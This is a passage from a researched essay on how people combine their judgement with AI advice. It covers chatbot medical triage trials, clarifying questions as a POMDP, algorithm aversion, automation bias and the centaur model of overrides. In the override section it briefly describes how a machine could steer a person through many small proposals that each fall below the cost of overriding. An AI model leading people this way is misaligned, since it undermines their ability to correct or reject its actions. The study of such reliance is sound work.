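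The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of whether a decision was right. Models for these hotlines predict whether authorities will remove a child from the home, but some children are at risk and can be helped without being removed. If a worker overrules a low score and the family receives useful help, the decision may look like a mistake in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained to predict removals did not. Some apparent errors by experts may therefore reflect knowledge of risks that the chosen outcome doesn't measure.

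### Is the knowledge badly weighted, or is it noise?

The experiments suggest that people often have valuable private information but combine it poorly with the machine's advice. Radiologists benefited from seeing the patient's history, and this benefit did not clearly change when they also saw the program's predictions. They erred in how they used the predictions. People estimating house prices also made good use of features that the model lacked.

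However, these experiments provide little evidence about imagined exceptions, because the researchers supplied the private information and had reason to think it was relevant. A participant who saw two bathrooms listed in the table could take that as fact. Bail judges had to decide for themselves what made a defendant exceptional, and most of them did so badly. The results may therefore differ partly because of the kind of information involved, as well as the people and the tasks.

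If the main problem is that people weigh their information poorly, it makes sense to keep that information but change how it is combined with the machine's prediction, for example by asking people only to adjust the prediction. If they are mistaking noise for knowledge, their adjustments will preserve the mistakes, and limiting overrides would help more. Banning overrides entirely would also remove the good ones made by the best 10% of judges. An institution could instead let people override the machine if their past overrides have improved decisions, but it would need enough cases to separate skill from luck and a way to estimate the outcomes it never observed.

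## What is lost when a person has to describe the situation to the machine?

A radiologist or a bail judge can notice something the machine lacks and weigh it without describing it to the machine. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to put the situation into words, because the machine has only what they type. The person has to notice the important fact, judge it relevant, state it, understand the reply and act on it. If each of these five steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time. A question from the machine can bring out a fact that the person forgot or thought irrelevant. It can also lead them to notice something new, such as whether it hurts to bend their neck.

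### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the decisions people make at the end of this chain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

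The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Control participants could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
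|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People in the control group, who used their usual resources, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Because the control group also had help, the trial does not show whether using a chatbot is better than having no help.

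### Where the information went

The first of the two losses in the table is the fall in the average from about 95% to 69% between the first and second rows. The models had the same medical knowledge in both cases, so the fall probably came from a difference in what they were told about the patient. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16, but in the other nine they gave no more information.

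Participants had the symptoms in writing and were unlikely to miss them, so the problems began when they chose what to mention. One participant deliberately withheld facts to check the model's suggestions against them later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. Extra detail could also make the answers worse. Two models focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia", and two others gave a correct answer at first but added wrong ones after receiving more details.

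Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages to GPT-4o. It advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital at once. The second had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

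The second loss, from about 69% to under 34.5%, happened after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Part of the drop comes from their shorter lists, which had fewer chances to include a relevant condition. But even with a better description of the symptoms, these participants would still have needed help telling the good suggestions from the bad.

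### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Tests on written cases can still mislead if they leave out the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the chatbot is designed for follow-up questions that add context.

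Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 basic cases to six newer models. With the original wording and format, 81.8% of the answers were acceptable. The researchers then had the cases rewritten in a patient's voice, with every fact kept. Accuracy was 78.7% when the models answered freely and 84.4% when they had to pick a letter. Informal language therefore has little effect on accuracy when all the facts are included, so missing facts are the more likely cause of the first loss in the Oxford trial.

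In the four cases that were clear emergencies, half of the free answers counted as not urgent enough, compared with 17% in the original format. Yet all of those answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report. A test that ends after one message cannot score such an answer, because the answer's quality depends on what the patient does next.

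### Machines that ask

People rarely volunteer much information. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, which contained about 2.3 user messages each. In many of them, the user gave incomplete context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people often do not know which details to share and are willing to wait several turns for an answer if the chatbot's questions seem useful. In a blinded comparison, 130 people rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful than an ordinary one, but the ratings did not measure whether its answers were more accurate.

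*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of accuracy. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot, and the users described symptoms they really had. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. When a participant had a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five.

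The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Those that asked standard questions from medical training, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time. Those that chose their own questions included it 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result is more encouraging than the Oxford trial's, but Breda and colleagues scored only the machine's list. They did not test whether users understood it or made better decisions. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

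More information can also change which model looks better. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested the two models on the records of 160 patients with low back pain. Given only the main complaint, ChatGPT sorted 75.6% of the patients correctly and DeepSeek 84.4%. Given the answers to a structured questionnaire as well, ChatGPT sorted 93.1% correctly and DeepSeek 90.6%.

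A questionnaire supplies the right questions in advance, whereas a chatbot usually has to work out what to ask. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations, DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about past medical history 95% of the time, and even the best model on this measure failed 62% of the time. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had junior doctors and models question the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and took 40% fewer turns.

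### When is a question worth its cost?

A chatbot that asked about everything would exhaust its users and, in an emergency, waste time. The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce the loss from the final decision. This is like the marginal value of advice, except that the person is informing the machine. The question is worth asking if the expected reduction outweighs the time and effort it takes.

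Suppose 1,000 people tell the machine only that they have a terrible headache, and 20 of them have bleeding around the brain. Staying at home with a bleed counts as a loss of 100, and an unnecessary trip to hospital as a loss of 5, so the machine should advise going to hospital only when the probability of a bleed is above 4.8%. Here the probability is 2%, so it should advise everyone to stay at home, and the 20 people with bleeds bring the total loss to 2,000.

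The machine could first ask whether the headache came on suddenly. Suppose this is true of 90% of the people with a bleed and 10% of the others. Then 116 people answer yes, 18 of whom have a bleed, and the machine sends them all to hospital. The 98 unnecessary trips add 490 to the loss, and the two bleeds among people who answered no add 200. The total loss falls from 2,000 to 690, a reduction of 1.31 per person. The machine should ask the question unless the burden of answering it is greater than that.

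A second question may not help. For someone who said yes, the probability of a bleed is 15.5%. Suppose a stiff neck occurs in 60% of bleeds and 10% of other headaches. Even if this person's neck is not stiff, the probability falls to 7.5%, still above the threshold. Neither answer would change the advice, so the machine should stop asking and advise them to go to hospital.

The same example shows why the later stages of the conversation matter as much as the earlier ones. If half of the people who should answer yes misunderstand the first question and answer no, its value falls by half, to about 0.66. If everyone answers correctly but half of those sent to hospital stay at home, its value falls to the same figure.

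### Clarifying questions as a POMDP

A conversation is a series of such choices, so it fits the POMDP described earlier. The hidden state is the user's situation or intent, the observations are the user's messages, and the machine's actions are to ask a question or to stop and answer. Planning several turns ahead matters because the answers to two questions can together change the decision even when neither would alone.

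In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) use this model to test whether an assistant can work out what a user wants before it starts work. Their state consists of the full task, the user's current intent (how much of the task they have made clear so far) and the conversation. The assistant observes only the conversation. A second language model is given the full task and plays the user, revealing more of the task in response to the assistant's messages. In one example, the task is to buy a particular toy excavator, but the simulated user opens by asking for "something to keep him busy".

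After each turn, the researchers ask the assistant, in a separate thread, to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which is correct. Their main measure is how often the correct task is ranked first when the assistant stops asking. Guessing would achieve this 6.7% of the time. They also calculate a reward,

1.5 × (normalised rank of the correct task) − 0.02 × (number of turns),

where the normalised rank is 1 for first place and 0 for last. Moving up one place is worth 1.5/14, or about 0.107, so another turn is worth its cost if it raises the correct task by more than about a fifth of a place on average. A third measure, *information gain*, is the reduction in the assistant's uncertainty over the conversation.

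Dai and colleagues tested 14 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When the user's first request was vague, the models ranked the correct task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks. GPT-5.4 models usually stopped within about two turns and gained almost no information. But asking more questions was not enough. The smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged six to nine turns and was right in only 16% of the shopping tasks.

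The researchers also had 50 people take the assistant's role for five products, with users whose first requests were more specific. These 50 people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model. The best model reached 37%, and with so few sessions, the difference between it and the human result could be due to chance. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the median model's accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from good answers, but had not asked the questions needed to get them.

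Training the smallest Qwen3.5 model on the reward raised its accuracy on shopping tasks from 15.2% to 23.6%. Its mistakes changed more. The share of conversations that ended with a confident wrong answer fell from 53.0% to 18.8%, while the share that ended with an uncertain wrong answer rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. That could be useful, since a machine that detects its own uncertainty can ask again or warn the user.

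### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Simulated users make it easy to give every machine the same user, which is useful for comparing the machines' questions. If a model's questions never cover past illnesses, researchers can see the omission whether or not the simulated patient is realistic. It is much harder to simulate how real people would respond.

Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by replacing it with real people for three of the models. The models found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with the simulator, and the conversations were of similar length. But these people already knew which product they wanted, so the check does not cover users who are still unsure, change their minds or contradict themselves. Changing how the simulated user's intent developed also changed the scores.

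When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the results matched those of real participants much less closely. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Simulated patients and real people also identified the condition most often in different scenarios. Designers could therefore focus on the wrong cases even if they used a simulator that got the average right.

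Trials with real people can test the whole process, from a person's description to their decision. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare help from a language model with an ordinary internet search. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* began in July 2026 and aims to correct the failures seen in earlier trials. It plans to give 220 people either standard GPT-4o or a version that first asks about their history, then lists possible conditions with the likelihood of each and a recommended course of action. The new version changes both the questions and the form of the answer, so a better result would not show which change was responsible.

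## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Many participants in the Oxford chatbot trial left a relevant condition out of their final answers even though the model had suggested it. They may have doubted, misunderstood or overlooked the suggestion, and researchers cannot tell which from those answers alone. Researchers can learn more by also recording what people thought before they saw the advice.

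### Eight possible outcomes

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a first diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. Each of these three can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table shows how often each one occurred in two of the studies. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) on MRI scans. In the other, endoscopists diagnosed lesions in videos of the bowel.

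| First answer | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared mistake | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a shared mistake | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed right advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
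| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |

These counts describe results and don't measure how well anyone reasoned. A radiologist who sees strong signs of a tear may be justified in rejecting advice that later proves right.

### When disagreement leads to synergy

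Campagner and colleagues use these patterns to work out when a pair achieves synergy on yes-or-no questions. If the person never changes an answer that the machine shares, the final decision differs from the advice only when the person rejects it. Each rejection of wrong advice gives the pair one more correct answer relative to the machine, and each rejection of right advice gives it one fewer. The pair therefore beats the machine exactly when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where they keep their own answer. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person alone exactly when the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements where the person switches to its answer.

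Campagner and colleagues call these two conditions *human correction* and *algorithmic correction*. If people don't change answers that match the machine's, there is synergy if and only if both conditions hold.

When the knee radiologists disagreed with the machine, they chose well if they switched to its answer but not if they kept their own. They were right 46 times and wrong 21 times when they switched, so the advice helped them. When they kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They were 76% accurate alone and 77% accurate with advice, while the machine was 80% accurate. They changed an answer they shared with the machine only 12 times, too few to affect the outcome.

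The endoscopists met both conditions. They were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched. They scored 77% alone, the machine scored 73%, and they reached 80% with its advice. However, they also changed 418 answers that the machine agreed with, so the simplest form of the theorem does not apply. Under a second theorem, the two conditions still guarantee synergy if changes to shared answers are right at least as often as they are wrong. Here, 245 of these changes were right and 173 were wrong.

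In a third study, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays achieved synergy with the machine, even though they did more harm than good when they changed answers they shared with it. They corrected 10 shared mistakes but abandoned 16 shared right answers. In disagreements, they were right 45 times and wrong 9 when they kept their own answer, and right 38 times and wrong 5 when they switched. These margins easily outweighed the net loss of six on shared answers, and accuracy rose to 88%, from 79% for the orthopaedists alone and 78% for the machine.

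Only three of the seven studies found synergy, and in the other four the machine was more accurate than the clinicians alone. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in those four studies who were wrong at first kept their answer against right advice 59% to 84% of the time. If the knee radiologists had accepted 47 more of the 238 correct suggestions they rejected, they would have outperformed the machine. The problem seems to differ from the *dominance trap* that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting its mistakes, because clinicians who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time.

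Five of the seven studies used simulated advice, which no working program produced, and only the X-ray and bowel studies used real systems. With simulated advice, the researchers' choices affect how often the clinicians and the machine are wrong about the same cases. The five simulated studies are therefore better evidence of how clinicians respond to disagreement than of how often real systems lead to synergy.

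The endoscopists had the opposite weakness from the knee radiologists. They rejected only 23% of the right advice that could have corrected them, but gave up 36% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Several habits could produce these two patterns.

### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict from MBA students' applications how well they had done compared with their classmates. Some people first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over ten more rounds.

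People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, while people who had not seen it perform rated theirs at about 3.1. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

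The researchers varied people's experience in this way in four studies. In three, the effect was significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. It also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

The difficulty of the task may be part of the explanation. In the practice rounds, the model's predictions of a student's percentile were off by 23 points on average, and people's were off by 27. Answering 50 every time would have been off by about 25 if the students were spread evenly across the percentiles. The model was therefore useful but looked unimpressive, and nothing in the practice rounds showed how hard the students were to predict. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, the model's error was about half of people's. The effect persisted there but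 was less than half as strong, judging by the reported test statistics.

### Preferring advice from a machine

People who have not seen a machine make mistakes often prefer its advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) repeated the airline task without practice rounds. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves.

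In their other experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice but varied its label. They measured the *weight on advice*, which is how far people moved towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The weight on advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The label made a similar difference when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether two strangers would be attracted to each other.

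Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give less weight to the algorithm, the opposite of what happened.

This preference helped here because most of the advice was good. But people responded to the label before they had any evidence that the algorithm was accurate, so they would probably have given extra weight to bad advice too.

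### Holding on to a first answer

People who prefer a machine to other advisers may still give its advice too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. One person's guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the ideal weight on this advice was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. Other participants received the estimate of one randomly chosen person and gave it a weight of 0.24, when the ideal was about 0.5. The algorithm label increased the weight people gave the advice, but by much less than the advice's quality justified.

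This is a form of *anchoring*, or staying too close to a starting point, here one's own first answer. People plausibly do this because they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advice. Expertise may make the problem worse. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts of political and business events. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

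### Missing the machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine and miss its errors, even when the information needed to detect them is available. The 540 cases in which endoscopists abandoned a right answer fit this description, since they had seen the same videos and had already reached the correct diagnosis.

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment that linked inaccurate AI predictions to bad decisions by their users. The experiment involved 450 nursing students, 12 licensed nurses and 10 past patient cases (Labroots, *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong*, 2025). In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers who studied nurses report that the nurses did not reliably recognise when predictions were wrong. They think the predictions changed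 how the nurses assessed patients in the first place, and they reject the common explanation that such errors come from laziness. If they are right, telling nurses to try harder would not help much.

Reliance may also change over time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a theory in which people start out averse to algorithms, learn to use them well, and eventually become so dependent that they stop judging when to trust them. Most experiments last a single session, so they cannot detect this change.

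### Misjudged confidence

People have to recognise when they are likely to be wrong to choose well between their own answer and the machine's. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and a program in 80, with independent errors. They disagree in 35 cases, of which the program is right in 20 and the doctor in 15. If the doctor cannot tell who is right in these cases and accepts the program's answer in a random half of them, the doctor's final answers will be right in 77.5 of the 100 cases on average. The doctor would do best by always accepting the program's answer, which gives 80.

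Now suppose the doctor tends to feel unsure when wrong, and accepts the program's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it is right and only 3 of the 15 where it is wrong. The score rises to 88, which the doctor could not have reached by raising or lowering trust in the program equally across all cases.

People's confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to whether they or the model is more accurate. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and set stricter standards for others. People given the easier target had more confidence in their own forecasts (3.20, compared with 2.67) but about the same confidence in the model, and they chose the model less often. But the easier target also made the model's forecasts more likely to succeed, so it was no reason for people to prefer their own.

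People are generally more likely to accept advice when the machine's stated confidence is high compared with their own, according to earlier experiments that *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) used to simulate users. This tendency improves decisions only if the difference in confidence reflects a difference in accuracy.

### Admissions officers who barely responded

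Professionals making real decisions may respond differently from participants in an experiment. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's prediction of whether the university would admit the applicant. The researchers trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score to display.

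The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

The data rule out an increase of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would still be a large relative change.

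Officers admitted applicants with high scores more often. The experiment suggests that this was mostly because the scores and the decisions reflected the same strengths in the applications, though someone looking only at the records might conclude that the scores were driving the decisions.

This may not be a case of under-reliance. The officers could read the essays and school records that the models used, as well as recommendation letters that the models lacked. The score may therefore have added almost nothing to what they knew, and an ideal reasoner might have ignored it too. The university also presented it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences. Admissions decisions also have no correct answer, so researchers cannot count how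 often officers were right or wrong to reject the advice.

Their review of other research finds no general rule about whether people catch a machine's errors. Workers at a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed an incorrect one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In an experiment, people monitoring automated decisions were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Some overrides also reflect different aims. Judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores, perhaps because they thought youth deserved leniency. A measure based only on reoffending would count some of these decisions as rejections of right advice.

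### Explanations and forced reflection

Explanations could help people judge whether particular advice is right, but in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, they were associated with poor results unless people also learned the outcomes. Campagner and colleagues cite warnings in several papers that explanations can make people defer more because they are persuasive, while *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

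People's ability to tell right advice from wrong may depend on whether they can check the explanation. If a program highlights part of an X-ray, an orthopaedist can look there for a fracture. A patient who reads a fluent paragraph about why a headache is harmless may have no way to test it, and a language model can write an equally fluent paragraph for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is about this risk.

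Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people think about a question before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that it can reduce over-reliance. One version asks people for their own answer first, which Campagner and colleagues recommend as a way to slow people down. But all seven of their medical studies already did this, and the endoscopists still gave up more than a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so asking for a first answer is not enough on its own. None of the counts come from clinicians who saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them whether answering first helped or made people hold on more firmly to their mistakes.

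Reliance is harder to measure with language models because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report usually has no initial answer of their own to compare with the final one. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for signs of over-reliance in users' behavior during the conversation, which can reveal problems that the finished work does not.

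How much people say they rely on advice is a separate measure from how often they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records both for a system's predictions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests forced reflection in AI-assisted writing and measures trust, over-reliance and how critically people feel they are thinking. A person could feel more critical without catching more errors, so a remedy that improves only that feeling would not improve decisions.

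### Giving people more of the situation

People may also rely on a machine because they lack the information to judge for themselves. *Situation awareness* means knowing the facts about a situation that one needs for one's task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that the team member who needs a piece of information must have it, even if a teammate already does.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this with 90 people who acted as commanders of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten trials, a computer proposed a landing path for a probe, and the participant had to approve or abort the landing. Everyone saw six charts of the path's properties, such as speed and heating. Some groups also saw the conditions behind the proposal: the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms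 and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Participants made a first decision, saw the computer's recommendation and then made a final decision.

People's first decisions usually matched the computer's 60% to 85% of the time without the extra information and 80% to 95% of the time with it. Final agreement averaged about 90% in every group, because people without the information were more likely to switch to the computer's answer after disagreeing with it.

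Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a reduction in over-reliance, but the computer in their experiment was always right, so nobody could follow wrong advice and every switch to its answer was an improvement. The information made people better at deciding for themselves and less dependent on the computer, but it did not improve their final decisions. A later experiment, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, varied the computer's reliability. It found that this kind of information reduced over-reliance and that participants could tell when to trust the recommendations.

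The Mars experiment also tested a form of forced reflection, in which some participants had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain before deciding. This did not significantly improve their decisions, and they tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating. Studying the charts more carefully could not reveal a dust storm that the charts did not show. The information about conditions also took effort to use, but participants who had it were less frustrated and felt that they had performed better.

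However, sharing the machine's information has a drawback, because the person and the machine then rely on more of the same data. A commander who sees the same weather data as the computer can notice when the computer has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. But if the data are wrong, both will probably make the same mistake.

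## When can a machine steer a series of decisions that a person may overrule?

The commanders in the Mars experiment judged each landing separately. But many machines propose one action after another, and when a person rejects one proposal, the next has to start from the resulting situation. If a car plans to leave the motorway at the third exit and the driver takes the wheel and leaves at the second, the rest of the plan is useless.

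The best plan for a machine acting alone can be a poor plan for a machine that a person may overrule. Suppose an unusual route is worth 10 if the driver accepts both of its odd-looking turns and 0 otherwise, while an ordinary route is always worth 7. If the driver has an 80% chance of accepting each turn, independently of the other, the unusual route is worth only 6.4 on average. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) studies people who follow only some of the advice they receive, and its simulations show that plans can perform far worse when they ignore this partial compliance. The centaur model of Çelikok and colleagues goes further by explaining why a person would accept one proposal and reject another.

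### The override rule

Overriding the machine's proposal burdens the person by an amount c, which stands for whatever made them want to delegate the task, such as the effort of driving. The machine cannot remove any option, and the person may override every proposal. Designers can also give the machine a penalty or a reward for each override. A penalty makes sense in a car, but in an aircraft a reward could encourage the machine to get a pilot who is losing attention to take over.

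Let b be the person's belief about the state. V(b) is the total reward they expect from following their own best plan from now on. Q(b, a) is the total they expect if the machine's action, a, goes ahead now and their own best plan follows. Overriding is then worth V(b) − c to them, and accepting is worth Q(b, a). They override when the first is greater, which means when

V(b) − Q(b, a) > c.

The left side is the value the person expects to lose by accepting the proposal. If their own plan is worth 10 and the proposal would reduce this to 9.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so they override if the override cost is 0.2 and accept if it is 0.5. The person estimates these values from their own view of the task, which may be wrong. A person with a very low override cost rejects good proposals over small disagreements (under-reliance), while one with a very high override cost accepts almost anything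 (over-reliance).

The rule describes a *machine-optimistic* person, who expects the machine to agree with them from the next step onward. Without this expectation, they would have to predict all the machine's later proposals and their own responses. Çelikok and colleagues chose this simplification because optimism is a common human shortcut, and they present it as one of many possible models.

Because such a person looks only one step ahead, a machine can use a series of small steps to lead them far from what they would have chosen. Suppose the override cost is 0.3 and, by the person's own estimate, each of 20 proposals loses 0.2. They will accept all 20 because each loss is smaller than the override cost, even though the total loss of 4 is far more than the 0.3 for a single override. This helps a person whose view of the task is wrong, but a machine with a faulty model could lead a well-informed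 person into bad decisions in the same way.

### When the machine already knows the person's mistake

The model builds on *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017), in which the person and the machine see the same state and have the same goals but differ on what actions will lead to. The machine is given the person's mistaken view and the penalty for an override. It commits to a complete policy in advance. The person knows this policy and chooses the best response according to their own view.

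One of their simulations involved a motorway where faster lanes carried a higher risk of an accident. The simulated driver overestimated this risk, by a factor of 25 in some runs, and so preferred a lane that was slower than the best one. A machine that planned around the mistake did considerably better than either the driver alone or a machine that ignored the disagreement. When overriding carried only a small penalty, the machine that ignored the disagreement did even worse than the driver alone, because the driver still imposed their own choices but also incurred the penalty for each override.

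Dimitrakakis and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss from ignoring the disagreement. This limit is proportional to the largest difference between the two views' transition probabilities, multiplied by 1/(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. They used δ = 0.95, which makes this factor 400, so even a small disagreement about each step could matter a great deal over a long series.

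Çelikok and colleagues dropped the requirements that the machine know exactly what the person misunderstands and that the person know the machine's complete policy, which are rarely met in practice. Their simulated person sees only the current proposal, and the machine has to learn the person's view and override cost as it goes. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the predecessor, had already found in simulations that the machine can be useful even when its beliefs about the person are inaccurate.

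### Learning from overrides

The machine can learn from every response, because the person overrides only when the loss they expect from accepting exceeds their override cost. Suppose the machine proposes a detour, and its model allows the person's expected loss to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and their override cost to be 0.2 or 0.4, which gives six combinations. If the person overrides, three remain: a loss of 0.3 with a cost of 0.2, and a loss of 0.5 with either cost. If the person would expect to lose 0.3 from a second proposal under all three, their response to it will show whether the cost is 0.2 or 0.4. The action the person chooses instead of the machine's proposal also shows what they consider best.

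The person's view of the task and their override cost become part of the hidden state of a POMDP. It can then be worth making a proposal partly to learn from the person's response. Çelikok and colleagues' program chooses proposals by simulating many possible futures, each with one candidate model of the person. The candidates can vary continuously, but many predict the same behaviour, so a limited set is enough. The program used 2,000 candidates in one experiment and 1,200 in the other.

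The simulated people never respond by mistake, so a single response can rule out a candidate completely. Real people sometimes override by accident or accept a proposal because they were not paying attention. A machine that treated every response as deliberate could discard the right candidate.

### A detour around temptation

In the first experiment, the person wants to reach a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From far away they expect to resist, but when they get close they give in and later regret it. The person has asked the machine to drive them to the vegan restaurant, so giving in counts as a mistake.

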